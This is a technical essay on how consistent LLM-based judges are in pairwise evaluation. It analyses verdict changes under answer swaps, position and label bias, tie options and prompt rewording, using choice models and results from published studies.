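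These changes came from swapping the order of the answers. Brocai and Becker ran the four open-weight judges deterministically, so a rerun in the same order should have returned the same verdict even for the most evenly matched pair. The two GPT-5.4 judges didn't support deterministic output, so their rates may include some sampling noise.

On ASAP, 28% of pairs had identical human scores, but a six-point scale is too coarse to separate equal essays from slightly unequal ones. Vote margins are also noisy when there are few voters. If people are evenly split over a pair, three voters will be unanimous 25% of the time. People may also judge answers by different criteria from the template's.

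Some verdicts changed even when people ranked the two answers far apart. Brocai and Becker attribute this to the model treating those answers as close. This is plausible, but it could become circular again. Without separate evidence of how far apart the answers are for the judge, any flip on such a pair can be explained by saying that they were close for the judge.

Flips on distant pairs matter more for rankings than flips on close pairs. In the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the verdict's log-likelihood by the size of the gap in strength, so a reversal on a near tie carries almost no information about the ranking. Across the twelve combinations of judge and collection, consistency on distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well the judge reproduced the human ranking. For close pairs, the correlation was 0.25 and not statistically significant. The difference fits the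 model, but twelve points from six judges is a small sample.

### Scores, reward models and deliberate errors

Another way to measure the gap, which takes less compute, is to have a model score each answer separately and subtract the scores. This fails when the scores bunch together. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the MT-Bench answers in Ayyagari's study an average of 9.58 out of 10. With whole-number scores, at least 58% must have been tens, and any two answers that both score ten have a measured gap of zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers an average of 7.64, so a one-point gap may not mean the same thing for both judges.

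Scores given to each answer separately can also disagree with pairwise verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* had each judge score every answer twice, then checked whether the answer with the higher average also won the direct comparison. GPT-5-Chat's scores and verdicts agreed 78% of the time on an easier set of answers and 42% of the time on a harder one. DeepSeek-V3's agreed 20% of the time on the harder set. Random scores without ties would pick the winner about half the time, so the rates below 50% probably mean that many answers received equal scores. Yagubyan also describes pairwise verdicts that look decisive even though the separate scores barely differ.

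A judge's scores aren't fully independent of its verdicts, since one misreading of an answer could affect both. A separate reward model, trained to score answers, avoids part of this problem, but it may share the judge's biases if both learned from similar data.

Another option is to damage one answer deliberately, for example by inserting a factual error or deleting a necessary step. The evaluator then knows which answer is worse, and the number of errors of the same kind gives a rough measure of the gap. However, one judge may detect a wrong date that another misses, and there is no natural way to compare a wrong date with a missing step. The gaps are also artificial, and because natural answers differ in many ways at once, results on damaged copies may not carry over to them.

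### SAGE's easy and hard answers

The largest comparison of answers that are close in quality with answers that are far apart is SAGE, a test suite that *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduced in December 2025. Its 650 questions come from RewardBench2, a benchmark for judges and reward models, and WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Each question has two sets of six answers. The SAGE-Easy set comes from six models of very different ability, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama 3.2 1B, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers in the SAGE-Hard set.

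The researchers used a reward model to check that the hard answers were more similar in quality. For each question, they divided the standard deviation of the six scores by their mean, and this ratio was lower for SAGE-Hard. But the ratio depends on where the scale puts its zero, so adding ten points to every score would lower it without changing the gaps between answers. Human annotators took 7.3 minutes per comparison on the easy set and 10.4 on the hard one. That supports the claim that the second set is harder, although longer answers could also have slowed them down.

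Each judge compared all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts. The first measure, intra-pair instability, is the share of pairs for which the two orders gave different results, including a win in one order and a tie in the other. The second, weak total order violation, is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. Five of the thirteen judges show the range:

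| Judge | Pairs that changed, easy | Pairs that changed, hard | Corrections needed, easy | Corrections needed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% | 1.92 | 6.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% | 4.43 | 7.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.41 | 8.87 |

All thirteen judges were less consistent on the hard set, and the typical rate of inconsistency roughly tripled. (According to the paper's abstract, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but its results list 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat.) The large differences between judges on the same hard answers again suggest that closeness alone doesn't determine the rate. Training also matters, since the specialized judge M-Prometheus-7B changed its verdict on 52.8% of the hard pairs, compared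 with 81.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, the general model it was built from.

Sampling noise probably doesn't explain most of these changes. In a separate check, SAGE's developers repeated 800 comparisons 20 times each and concluded that a new verdict would match the most common one at least 97% of the time. Two repeats would therefore disagree at most about 6% of the time, far below the rates on the hard set. The developers don't say which judge or answer set they used, so 6% may be too low for some judges on hard pairs.

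SAGE doesn't completely isolate the effect of closeness. Its hard answers all come from one capable model, while its easy ones include answers from much weaker models, so the two sets may also differ in length, style and complexity. Replacing Gemini's hard answers with ones from Qwen3-235B barely changed Qwen3-4B's rate (38.6% instead of 38.8%), so a quirk of Gemini's writing is unlikely to be the cause, but Qwen3-235B's answers could be just as long and complex. The human-rated texts in Brocai and Becker's study are better evidence on this point because the same texts appear in pairs with different gaps.

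People were less consistent on the hard pairs too. Twenty graduate students judged answers to a sample of 50 questions, and the results for the two orders differed on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. Different students judged the two orders, so these figures measure disagreement between people, not how often one person would reverse a repeated choice.

### Do judges change their criteria?

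The SAGE paper proposes a different explanation, called "situational preference". A judge may apply different criteria to the same question depending on which answers it compares, for example rewarding detail in one pair and brevity in the next. In a test of this idea, the judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair. This reduced intra-pair instability by 16.1% and the number of corrections by 11.0%.

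The result suggests that criteria matter, but about 84% of the instability remained. The test also doesn't control for the extra text that a rubric gives the judge to reason from. That text could itself reduce inconsistency, as more reasoning did in another of the paper's experiments, with gpt-oss-120b. A fairer comparison would have the judge write a new rubric of the same length for every pair. Any remaining advantage of the fixed rubric would then come from keeping the criteria constant.

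The two measures also overlap so much that the second adds little evidence about whether criteria shift from pair to pair. If a judge gives contradictory verdicts in the two orders, at least one of them must be corrected, so the number of corrections is at least fifteen times the instability rate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, that minimum is 3.75 of the 4.08 corrections. Across the thirteen judges, it accounts for between 89% and 98% of the corrections, so nearly all the apparent inconsistency across answers is contradiction within single pairs.

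This makes the rubric result harder to interpret. If the rubric had only reduced contradictions within pairs, corrections should have fallen by about 14% to 16%, assuming the tested judge resembled the thirteen. They fell by 11.0%, so corrections not due to those contradictions, where changes of criteria between pairs should appear, seem to have increased. This doesn't prove that the criteria became less stable, because a contradictory pair can be corrected in either direction, which can hide conflicts with other pairs. With fewer contradictory pairs, fewer of these conflicts are hidden.

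Shifting criteria could also produce cycles. A judge might prefer X to Y for accuracy, Y to Z for clarity and Z to X for brevity. Brocai and Becker looked for cycles in sets of three texts, after treating a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. They found a cycle rate of 0.0% for every judge on both collections. In the most common inconsistency, X tied with Y and Y tied with Z, but X and Z didn't tie. Small gaps can explain this, because two differences that are each too small to decide a verdict may add up to one that is large enough. However, readability and essay quality are fairly narrow criteria, so cycles might be more common for open-ended questions.

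Changing criteria and near-equality are compatible explanations. If X is better than Y on every criterion, X wins however the judge weighs them. The weights can change the verdict only when each answer is better on some criteria. In that case, the weights are one of the things that can vary between calls, and the gap between the answers determines whether the variation is large enough to change the winner.

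### Equal answers and incomparable answers

Two answers can have an average gap of zero because they are equally good in every respect or because each is much better in a different respect. Philosophers call options incomparable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent incomparable answers because it gives each answer a single strength.

Suppose X is three points more accurate than Y, and Y is three points clearer than X. On each call, the judge gives one criterion a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4, with accuracy and clarity equally likely to get the larger weight. The gap is then +0.6 or −0.6. In a second pair, X and Y are equal on both criteria, so the gap is always zero. With a steepness of 5, the disagreement rates are:

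| Condition | Each answer better in one respect | Answers equal in both respects |
|---|---|---|
| Weights vary between calls | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy always has a weight of 0.6 | 9% | 50% |
| Weights vary, X's accuracy improves by 0.5 | 49% | 35% |

Repeating the comparison unchanged can't distinguish the two pairs, since repeated verdicts disagree half the time for both. Fixing the criteria stabilizes the verdict only for the pair with opposing strengths. Slightly improving X breaks the tie between equal answers but hardly affects a pair in which each answer has a large advantage. An evaluator could try each change separately to find out which kind of near tie is causing the flips.

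SAGE offers weak evidence that opposing strengths make verdicts less consistent. On the hard set, ten of the thirteen judges were more consistent on mathematics questions than overall, and in mathematics a correct solution usually outweighs style. But correct and incorrect solutions also differ greatly in quality, so larger quality gaps could also explain the higher consistency.

### What a tie option changes

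A judge that must pick a winner can't mark two answers as equal. A tie option makes this possible, but it also creates two new boundaries where the verdict can waver, one between a win for X and a tie and the other between a tie and a win for Y.

Suppose the judge declares a tie whenever its noisy impression of the gap is between −0.5 and +0.5. The two judges from the first table then have these disagreement rates:

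| Judge and gap | No tie option | With ties, any change | With ties, X to Y or Y to X only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep judge, gap 0 | 50% | 7% | 0.1% |
| Steep judge, gap 0.5 | 3.5% | 50% | less than 0.1% |
| Shallow judge, gap 0 | 50% | 65% | 29% |
| Shallow judge, gap 0.5 | 47% | 62% | 27% |

For the steep judge, the tie option moves the peak in instability from a gap of zero to the edge of the tie range, so a pair with a modest but real difference becomes the least stable. If every change of verdict counts, the shallow judge becomes less consistent at both gaps, because its noise now spreads over three verdicts. Reversals from one winner to the other become rarer for both judges.

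Reversal rates from judges with and without a tie option are hard to compare. SAGE's template allowed ties, and its instability measure counts a tie in one order and a win in the other as a full inconsistency. Brocai and Becker's templates asked which text was easier or which essay was better, without offering a tie. A judge with no clear preference still had to pick one, and the order of the texts could determine its choice.

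## When does the order of the answers decide the verdict?

Most templates label the first answer "Assistant A" and the second "Assistant B", so swapping two answers changes both their positions and their labels. If the judge then picks a different winner, it may favor one position in the prompt, or it may just be more likely to write "A" than "B", and this kind of swap can't separate the two effects.

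### Place or label?

An evaluator can separate the effect of position from the effect of the label by adding prompts in which the first answer is labeled B and the second is labeled A. Suppose the two answers are equally good, coming first adds 0.5 to an answer's log-odds of winning (the natural logarithm of the odds), and having the label A adds 0.3. With the usual labels, the first answer gets both advantages, 0.8 in total, and wins 69% of the time. With the labels reversed, the second answer gets the 0.3, so the first answer leads by only 0.2 and wins 55% of the time. Half the sum of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the effect of position, 0.5, and half their difference gives the effect of the label, 0.3.

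Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on exam questions and found that the order of the options mattered a lot. Moving every correct answer to option A raised Llama 30B's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to option D instead lowered it to 41.2%.

They then measured the share of correct answers a model found under each label. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on the exam benchmark MMLU, the standard deviation of this share across labels was 5.5 percentage points with the usual labels and 5.1 with the labels in shuffled order. It fell to 1.0 when the options had no labels and the model had to write out its choice. They concluded that the differences came mainly from a tendency to write certain labels. However, removing the labels also changes the task, and some models, including Llama 30B, still had a pronounced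 preference for options in certain positions.

Later results are less favorable to the label explanation. *When Benchmarks are Targets*, a 2024 paper on the sensitivity of leaderboards, replaced the letters with rare symbols and found that the bias persisted and changed unpredictably. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), models saw only the answer options of legal exam questions. Claude Sonnet tended to choose the last option, and changing the labels altered the strength of this tendency (from 0.31 to 0.48) more than its direction. The paper concludes that the bias depends mainly on an option's position and secondarily on its label.

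Whether the label or the position has more influence therefore seems to depend on the model. These experiments also used multiple-choice questions, where the options are short and the model often answers with one letter, so the results may not carry over to a judge that compares two long answers. Evaluators would need to run the relabelled prompts themselves to find out which effect their judge has. The distinction doesn't matter for counting flips, but it matters for choosing a remedy, because new labels can't remove a preference for a position.

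### What inside the model could cause a preference for a place?

Researchers have proposed two causes in the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all LLMs. One is causal attention, which lets each token draw only on the tokens before it, so the model can use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. The other is position encoding, which represents where tokens are in the text. In the most common type, rotary position embedding (RoPE), a token's influence tends to fade with distance, which favors the answer nearer to the verdict.

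Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, argue that only these two parts of a transformer can produce a position effect, because all other operations treat a token the same way wherever it is. They tested this by changing both parts at once. Their method, PINE, lets the two answers attend to each other and assigns them new positions using attention scores that don't depend on the original order. They prove that the model's output is then the same for both orders. On pairs of reasoning answers from the benchmark RewardBench, PINE improved the judges' performance by 8 to 10 percentage points.

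This shows that a position effect needs at least one of the two parts, but not how much each contributes. The proof also covers only the order of text blocks. If each block includes its label, giving the answers different labels changes the blocks themselves, so the judge could still prefer whichever answer is labeled "Assistant A".

*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) changed causal attention and position numbers separately, and measured the effect on internal values that rise or fall steadily with a token's position. For tokens 400 to 600, blocking attention to earlier tokens changed these values strongly, while subtracting 200 from the position numbers had only a minor effect. Altering just one of these values also changed the model's attention when it had to look up an entry in a list of 50. Causal attention is therefore the main source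 of this position signal, at least for retrieval.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained small models on data in which every position was equally useful, and the models still favored earlier tokens. More attention layers strengthened this bias, while RoPE weakened it. Training data can also create a preference. When the data favored the first and last positions, models with position encoding learned to favor both.

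Causal attention and RoPE have opposing effects on position bias, which could explain why some judges favor the first answer and others the second. This is still a hypothesis, because the experiments that changed one model component at a time used retrieval and toy tasks, not pairwise judging. Evaluators can't run such experiments on commercial judges because they don't have access to the models' internals.

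### Adding order to the choice model

Order fits into the logistic choice model as a single extra term. If b is the advantage of coming first, in log-odds, the probability of picking X is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(kd + b))) when X comes first, and

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(kd − b))) when X comes second.

A negative b favors the second answer. *DIAL* (2026) traces order effects in Bradley–Terry models to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues' model of multiple choice is equivalent. It multiplies the LLM's prior probability of choosing a label by the probability it assigns based on the content, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. With two options, a prior probability of 69% for the first is the same as b = 0.8.

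The next table uses b = 0.8 and k = 1. The last two columns show how often two calls disagree.

| Quality gap | X wins when first | X wins when second | Disagreement, same order | Disagreement, opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 43% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 43% | 41% | 54% |
| 1 | 86% | 55% | 37% | 46% |
| 2 | 94% | 77% | 23% | 26% |
| 3 | 98% | 90% | 11% | 12% |

The advantage of coming first is the same in every row, but swapping the order changes the probability that the judge chooses X by 38 percentage points at a gap of 0 and by 8 at a gap of 3. The order changes which answer the judge favors only when the gap is smaller than 0.8 (b/k in general). At a gap of 1, the judge favors X in both orders, but only barely when X comes second.

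A constant shift toward one position therefore predicts that order matters most on close pairs. Brocai and Becker found that swapping the texts changed far fewer verdicts when human ratings put them further apart. A constant shift could explain this, so it doesn't show that judges rely more on position when the texts are close. To test that, an evaluator would estimate the shift, b, separately for close and distant pairs, as half the difference between the log-odds of choosing an answer when it comes first and when it comes second. If b is the same for both groups, the quality gap alone explains why order changes fewer verdicts on distant pairs.

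In this model, if a judge returns its verdict as a single token, dividing its temperature by ten multiplies both kd and b by ten. Because b/k stays the same, the favored answer reverses on the same pairs as before, but the reversals become almost certain. At a gap of zero, the judge picks the first answer 99.97% of the time instead of 69%, so repeats in one order almost always agree and nearly every swap changes the winner.

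### Stable verdicts with a strong order effect

A judge that always picks the first answer never changes its verdict while the order is fixed. If the evaluator randomizes the order on every call, two calls have opposite orders half the time, and the judge then disagrees with itself. Its disagreement rate is 50%, the same as for a judge that tosses a coin. The evaluator can tell the two judges apart by recording the order of each call. The always-first judge disagrees with itself in 0% of same-order comparisons and 100% of opposite-order ones, while both rates are 50% for the coin-tossing judge.

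Norman and colleagues evaluated 21 models as judges in March and April 2026 and found some that partly resemble the always-first judge. They ran all judges at temperature zero, with caching off and built-in reasoning suppressed or kept to a minimum. For 17 judges, they also repeated each comparison three to five times and tried both orders. The pairs came from MT-Bench and JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs with labels for objective correctness.

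They describe their test–retest score as Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance agreement, but their numbers fit a plain agreement rate. For judges with three repeats, 1 minus the score is almost exactly twice the minority share, as a plain disagreement rate would be. (If one verdict out of three dissents, the minority share is one third and the disagreement rate is two thirds.) The "repeats" columns below therefore show 1 minus the score.

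| Judge | Repeats that disagree, MT-Bench | Change after swap, MT-Bench | Repeats that disagree, JudgeBench | Change after swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.8% | 18.9% | 2.1% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.2% | 12.2% | 8.5% | 21.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 11.2% | 18.1% | 12.2% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.1% | 13.7% | 13.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.3% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
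| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average of 17 judges | 5.6% | 9.9% | 8.7% | 17.3% |

Qwen and MiniMax changed about the same share of their MT-Bench verdicts when the answers were swapped. Qwen's repeated calls almost never disagreed, so nearly all of its changes came from the order. MiniMax's repeated calls disagreed 11.2% of the time, and its swap rate exceeded that by about 7 percentage points. Across the judges, this excess averaged 4.3 points on MT-Bench and 8.6 on JudgeBench, though Claude Opus 4.6 showed none on either benchmark. These subtractions assume that the swap rates compare single calls. If Norman and colleagues compared majority verdicts, noise would explain less of the changes.

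The paper calls high stability combined with strong position bias the "consistency–bias paradox". Its two examples are Qwen, with a test–retest score of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 0.988 and 0.125. The shift model predicts this combination for any judge with little noise and a preference for one position, so the pattern is less paradoxical than the name suggests.

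The position-bias figure is hard to interpret. Norman and colleagues define it as the distance between 50% and the share of wins for position A, with every pair shown in both orders. A pair with the same winner in both orders gives each position one win. Without ties, only changed verdicts can move the share away from 50%, so the bias can't exceed half the swap rate. Qwen's 0.192 is about twice that limit. Ties may explain this. A tie doesn't count as a win for position A, so a judge that often declares ties would score high on this measure without favoring either position. The difference between Qwen's 0.8% and 18.9% is better evidence of an order effect.

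### Fifteen judges on two benchmarks

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, had already compared repeats with swaps for 15 judges, in a study of over 150,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, the judges compared answers by 30 models with those of one fixed model, Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, a software-design benchmark, they compared ten models' solutions with human ones. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, for a total of 7,040 verdicts. (Fifteen judges would give 105,600, so the larger total probably includes seven more judges from the appendix.)

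Shi and colleagues measured "repetition stability" by asking for the same verdict three times at temperature 1 and taking the share of the most common choice. This equals one minus the minority share, so over three repeats, the disagreement rate is about twice the distance from 1. Their "position consistency" is the share of pairs on which the judge made the same choice in both orders. For MT-Bench, the scores translate as follows:

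| Judge | Repetition stability | Repeats that disagree (approx.) | Position consistency | Change after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0% | 0.76 | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.97 | 6% | 0.62 | 38% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 6% | 0.82 | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 8% | 0.82 | 18% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 10% | 0.70 | 30% |
| o1-mini | 0.90 | 20% | 0.76 | 24% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that random variation doesn't explain the position bias of capable judges, because these judges' stability is generally above 0.85. Their argument is convincing for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But a stability of 0.85 still means that about 30% of repeats disagree, which could account for a large part of the changes after a swap. For o1-mini, noise could explain 20 of the 24 percentage points of change. These comparisons are rough because the repeats covered only a sample of the questions.

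A judge's sensitivity to answer order can vary widely between tasks. Llama 4 Scout, one of the judges in the appendix, changed 21% of its verdicts after a swap on MT-Bench and 88% on DevBench, where it almost always picked the second answer. Its stability on DevBench was 0.98, so an evaluator who checked only repeats would have rated it among the most reliable judges. The two benchmarks also use different templates and tie rules, so the difference can't be attributed to subject matter alone.

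Shi and colleagues also found that judges were more consistent when the quality gap was larger. They calculated the gap from the judges' own verdicts, as the distance between a candidate's win rate against the fixed opponent and 50%. A win in both orders counts as 1 toward the win rate, and a tie or an inconsistent pair counts as one half.

This definition makes part of the result automatic. If a judge contradicts itself on every pair, every pair counts as half a win, and the quality gap is zero however good the answers are. The gap can't exceed half the position consistency, so a gap of 0.4 requires a consistency of at least 0.8. But a small gap can occur with high consistency, since two evenly matched models could each win half the pairs with the same verdicts in both orders. The lower consistency found at small gaps is therefore still somewhat informative. Brocai and Becker's human ratings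 avoid this problem. Shi and colleagues' gap also describes two models over a set of questions, not two particular answers.

Consistency also depended on which model was the judge. In the regression for MT-Bench, leaving out the quality gap increased the unexplained variation in consistency by 25%, about the same as leaving out the judge's identity. On DevBench, leaving out the gap increased it by 24%, while leaving out the judge's identity increased it by 153%. Leaving out answer length increased it by less than 0.5% on both benchmarks.

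### Does a judge always favor the same position?

If the shift were a single constant, a judge would favor the same position on every pair. In the Spotify study *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) tested this with twelve repeats in each order at a temperature of 0.1. Three unnamed models compared search results or pairs of answers from four preference datasets. Vardasbi and colleagues call a judge repetition consistent on a pair if all twelve verdicts in one order agree, and permutation consistent if all 24 verdicts across both orders agree.

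At least one order gave twelve identical verdicts on all but 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest that a judge is stable when its preferred answer is also in its preferred position, and that its verdicts may vary when the two preferences conflict. In the shift model, the log-odds are kd + b in one order and kd − b in the other. If kd and b almost cancel in one order, they reinforce each other in the other order and produce a stable verdict. The low temperature also makes verdicts more stable. With b = 0.8 and a gap of zero, a single-token judge would give twelve identical verdicts in a given order only about 1% of the time at temperature 1, but 99.6% of the time at 0.1.

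The favored position often differed between pairs in the same dataset:

| Model and dataset | All 24 verdicts agree | First position favored | Second position favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-1, Emerton-DPO | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| LLM-2, Orca-DPO | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| LLM-1, search results | 73% | 3% | 24% |
| LLM-3, Py-DPO | 31% | 65% | 4% |

A constant shift fits LLM-3 on Py-DPO fairly well, but not LLM-1 on Emerton-DPO. LLM-1 favored the first position on about a third of the pairs and the second on about another third, so it would look almost unbiased when averaged over the dataset. Some of these pairs could be misclassified, because one stray verdict out of 24 is enough to make a pair inconsistent. But on the search results, many pairs of both kinds had verdicts split almost evenly between the two answers when both orders were counted together. Since the verdicts were almost always stable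 in at least one order, the usual winner must have changed with the order on most of these pairs.

The shift must therefore vary between pairs, including in direction. This makes the model more realistic but weaker, because if every pair has its own kd and b, the model can fit any two choice probabilities exactly and explains nothing by itself. It becomes testable again if something measurable, such as the type of question, predicts the shift. Vardasbi and colleagues don't claim to know why the direction varies.

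### Newer judges

Newer models still change some verdicts when the two answers are swapped. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three judges on 500 pairs from Chatbot Arena at temperature zero. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 12.6% of its verdicts after the swap, Gemma 4 26B changed 16.3% and gpt-oss-120b changed 20.0%. They didn't repeat the calls in the same order, so an unknown part of these rates is noise.

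The figure for Opus is more than three times the 3.8% that Norman and colleagues found on MT-Bench. The pairs and templates were different, and Yin and colleagues left the judges' default reasoning on. Results for Claude Haiku 4.5 also differ between studies. Norman and colleagues found a modest position bias of 0.041, while *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated a strong preference for the second position (−2.35) on a summarization dataset. These differences are a reason not to treat a position effect measured on one benchmark as a fixed property of the judge.

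Yin and colleagues also tried warning the judge about position bias. This reduced the changes to 13.6% for Gemma and 16.1% for gpt-oss-120b but increased them to 14.4% for Opus. The increase for Opus was only nine pairs, so it may be noise. Having the judge criticize and reconsider its own verdict made Opus and Gemma more consistent but gpt-oss-120b slightly less consistent.

### What averaging over both orders removes

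The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and combine the verdicts. If the judge's log-odds are available, their average is exactly kd, because +b and −b cancel. This works even if the shift differs from pair to pair. The average of the two choice probabilities also falls on the side of 50% that kd favors, but closer to 50% than it would without a position effect. With k = 1 and a gap of 1, X would win 73% of the time if position had no effect. Averaging the probabilities over both orders gives 70% if b is 0.8 and only 52% if b is 4. A strong position effect therefore makes real differences much harder to detect, even after averaging the probabilities.

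If the judge has no noise and the gap is smaller than b/k, the two orders always produce opposite verdicts. Each answer's win rate, averaged over the two orders, is exactly 50%, and more repeats won't change it. Many evaluators count such a pair as a tie, which is fair to both answers but discards whatever preference the judge had.

Averaging one call from each order also leaves a lot of sampling noise. With a gap of 1 and b = 0.8, both calls pick X 47% of the time, they split 46% of the time, and both pick Y 6% of the time. Vardasbi and colleagues found that making one call in each order was clearly less accurate than a majority vote over 24 calls. They also tested a method that keeps calling the judge in both orders until one answer is ahead. It matched the accuracy of the 24-call vote with an average of 3.1 to 9.4 calls per pair, depending on the model and task.

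Randomizing the order once per pair corrects less than judging each pair in both orders. Over many pairs, it keeps a constant shift toward one position from systematically favoring one model, but each verdict still contains the full position effect. Keeping the same order throughout also leaves the effect in every verdict, and counting flips won't reveal it.

Swapping the answers can't remove a preference for a feature of the answers themselves. If a judge favors long answers, the longer one keeps its advantage in both positions, and the average includes that advantage as part of kd. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparison data alone can't separate quality from such a preference for presentation, so evaluators need either an extra assumption or outside evidence, such as human labels. The prompt template also stays the same in both orders, so any effect of its wording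 remains in the average.

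## How much does the wording of the judging prompt change the verdict?

Rewording the template can change any of the three quantities in the choice model: the quality gap d, the judge's steepness k or the advantage b of coming first.

A change in b shifts which answer the judge favors. Because the template contains neither answer, it can favor X only through a feature X happens to have, such as being in the first position. Strengthening the judge's preference for long answers has a similar effect. Either shift matters most when the two answers are nearly tied.

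A change in k makes the judge more or less decisive. If position has no effect, the judge still favors the same answer in every pair, but its repeated verdicts disagree at a different rate.

When a new template changes d, the judge is applying different criteria, so a reversed verdict isn't an inconsistency. Suppose X is more accurate and Y is clearer. A template that stresses clarity could change d from +2 to −2, which would lower p from 0.88 to 0.12.

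### When do two templates ask for the same judgment?

Researchers often assume that reworded templates are semantically equivalent. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested judges on templates that differ only in wording. One asks which response to a question "is better", while another tells the judge to "pick the stronger response". Most people would probably treat these as the same request, but a judge that takes "stronger" to mean more forcefully argued may pick a different answer without contradicting itself.

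An automated audit checks that both templates in a pair call for the same set of answers, that "yes" doesn't mean opposite things in the two, that the vocabulary fits the task, and that the templates aren't near-duplicates. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't establish that the templates call for the same judgment. No independent person or model rated the 40 template pairs for equivalence. The templates also differ in layout. In the task of choosing the more relevant passage, the query appears 46% of the way through one template and 9% of the way through another.

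An earlier version of the benchmark, which Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew after review, contained a much clearer case of templates that were not equivalent. One factuality template asked whether a response contained errors, so "no" meant accurate, while in the other templates "no" meant inaccurate. A judge that answered both correctly was counted as contradicting itself. The apparent flip rate was almost the same for every judge, which revealed the problem. The first version also always put the correct answer first in pairwise comparisons, so a judge that always said "A" looked perfect. Its 75 items were written into the code, although the paper described them as coming from existing benchmarks.

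Adding "think step by step" to the prompt is a larger change than swapping "better" for "stronger", because the judge then samples an explanation before its verdict. Comparing templates with and without that instruction therefore can't isolate the effect of wording.

Rewording a prompt can change a judge's verdicts without changing its accuracy. If 5% of verdicts change from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although 10% of the verdicts have changed. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), Verma, Saha and colleagues had judges score how well models chose and ordered calls to software tools, then compared the scores with those of a rule-based program. Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed this alignment by at most 0.3 percentage points across 24 comparisons, but more of the individual scores could have changed than that figure suggests.

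### Rewording compared with rerunning

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested how much wording adds to ordinary noise by giving 25 judges 880 human-labeled items. The judges saw each item under two of the task's five templates, and also received identical prompts a second time. The loss from rewording is the agreement between repeats minus the agreement between templates. If verdicts agree 98% of the time on repeated prompts and 93% on reworded ones, the loss is 0.05.

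The items cover four tasks. Judges decided whether statements from TruthfulQA were accurate, rated the coherence of news summaries from 1 to 5, picked the more relevant of two passages on Covid-19, and picked the better of two MT-Bench answers. All judges had a 1,024-token limit and ran with reasoning suppressed where the provider allowed it. Temperature was zero for all judges except Claude Opus 4.7.

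| Task | Output | Items | Judges included | Agreement lost to rewording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 250 | 19 | 0.181 | 0.026 |
| Factuality | yes or no | 250 | 24 | 0.057 | 0.012 |
| Preference | A or B | 130 | 20 | 0.045 | 0.012 |
| Relevance | A or B | 250 | 24 | 0.034 | 0.010 |

The standard errors allow for similarities between models from the same company. For example, seven of the 25 judges come from Alibaba and may have similar sensitivities because they share training data and methods. Treating all judges as independent would shrink the standard errors by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. With the larger errors, all four losses still differ from zero, but only those for coherence and factuality are clearly above 0.02, which Bellibatlu and colleagues chose as the smallest loss of practical interest. They set this threshold after seeing the first judge's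 results.

Coherence has by far the largest loss, partly because a five-point scale gives a judge more ways to change its rating. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. That is still the largest of the four, but a different cut-off might have given a different figure. Most of the changed ratings moved by only one point, which wouldn't necessarily change a pairwise verdict.

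A choice between two options can also hide an effect. If a judge's probability of picking X falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the loss is only 0.036 at temperature 1 and zero at temperature 0. The small loss on relevance could therefore mean that judges are stable on this task, or that two possible outputs are too few to reveal a change.

Judges differ considerably on the same templates:

| Judge | Repeats that disagree, preference | Loss, preference | Loss, coherence |
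|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.2% | 0.131 | 0.330 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.081 | 0.206 |
| Mistral Medium | 1.5% | 0.069 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 0.058 | 0.332 |
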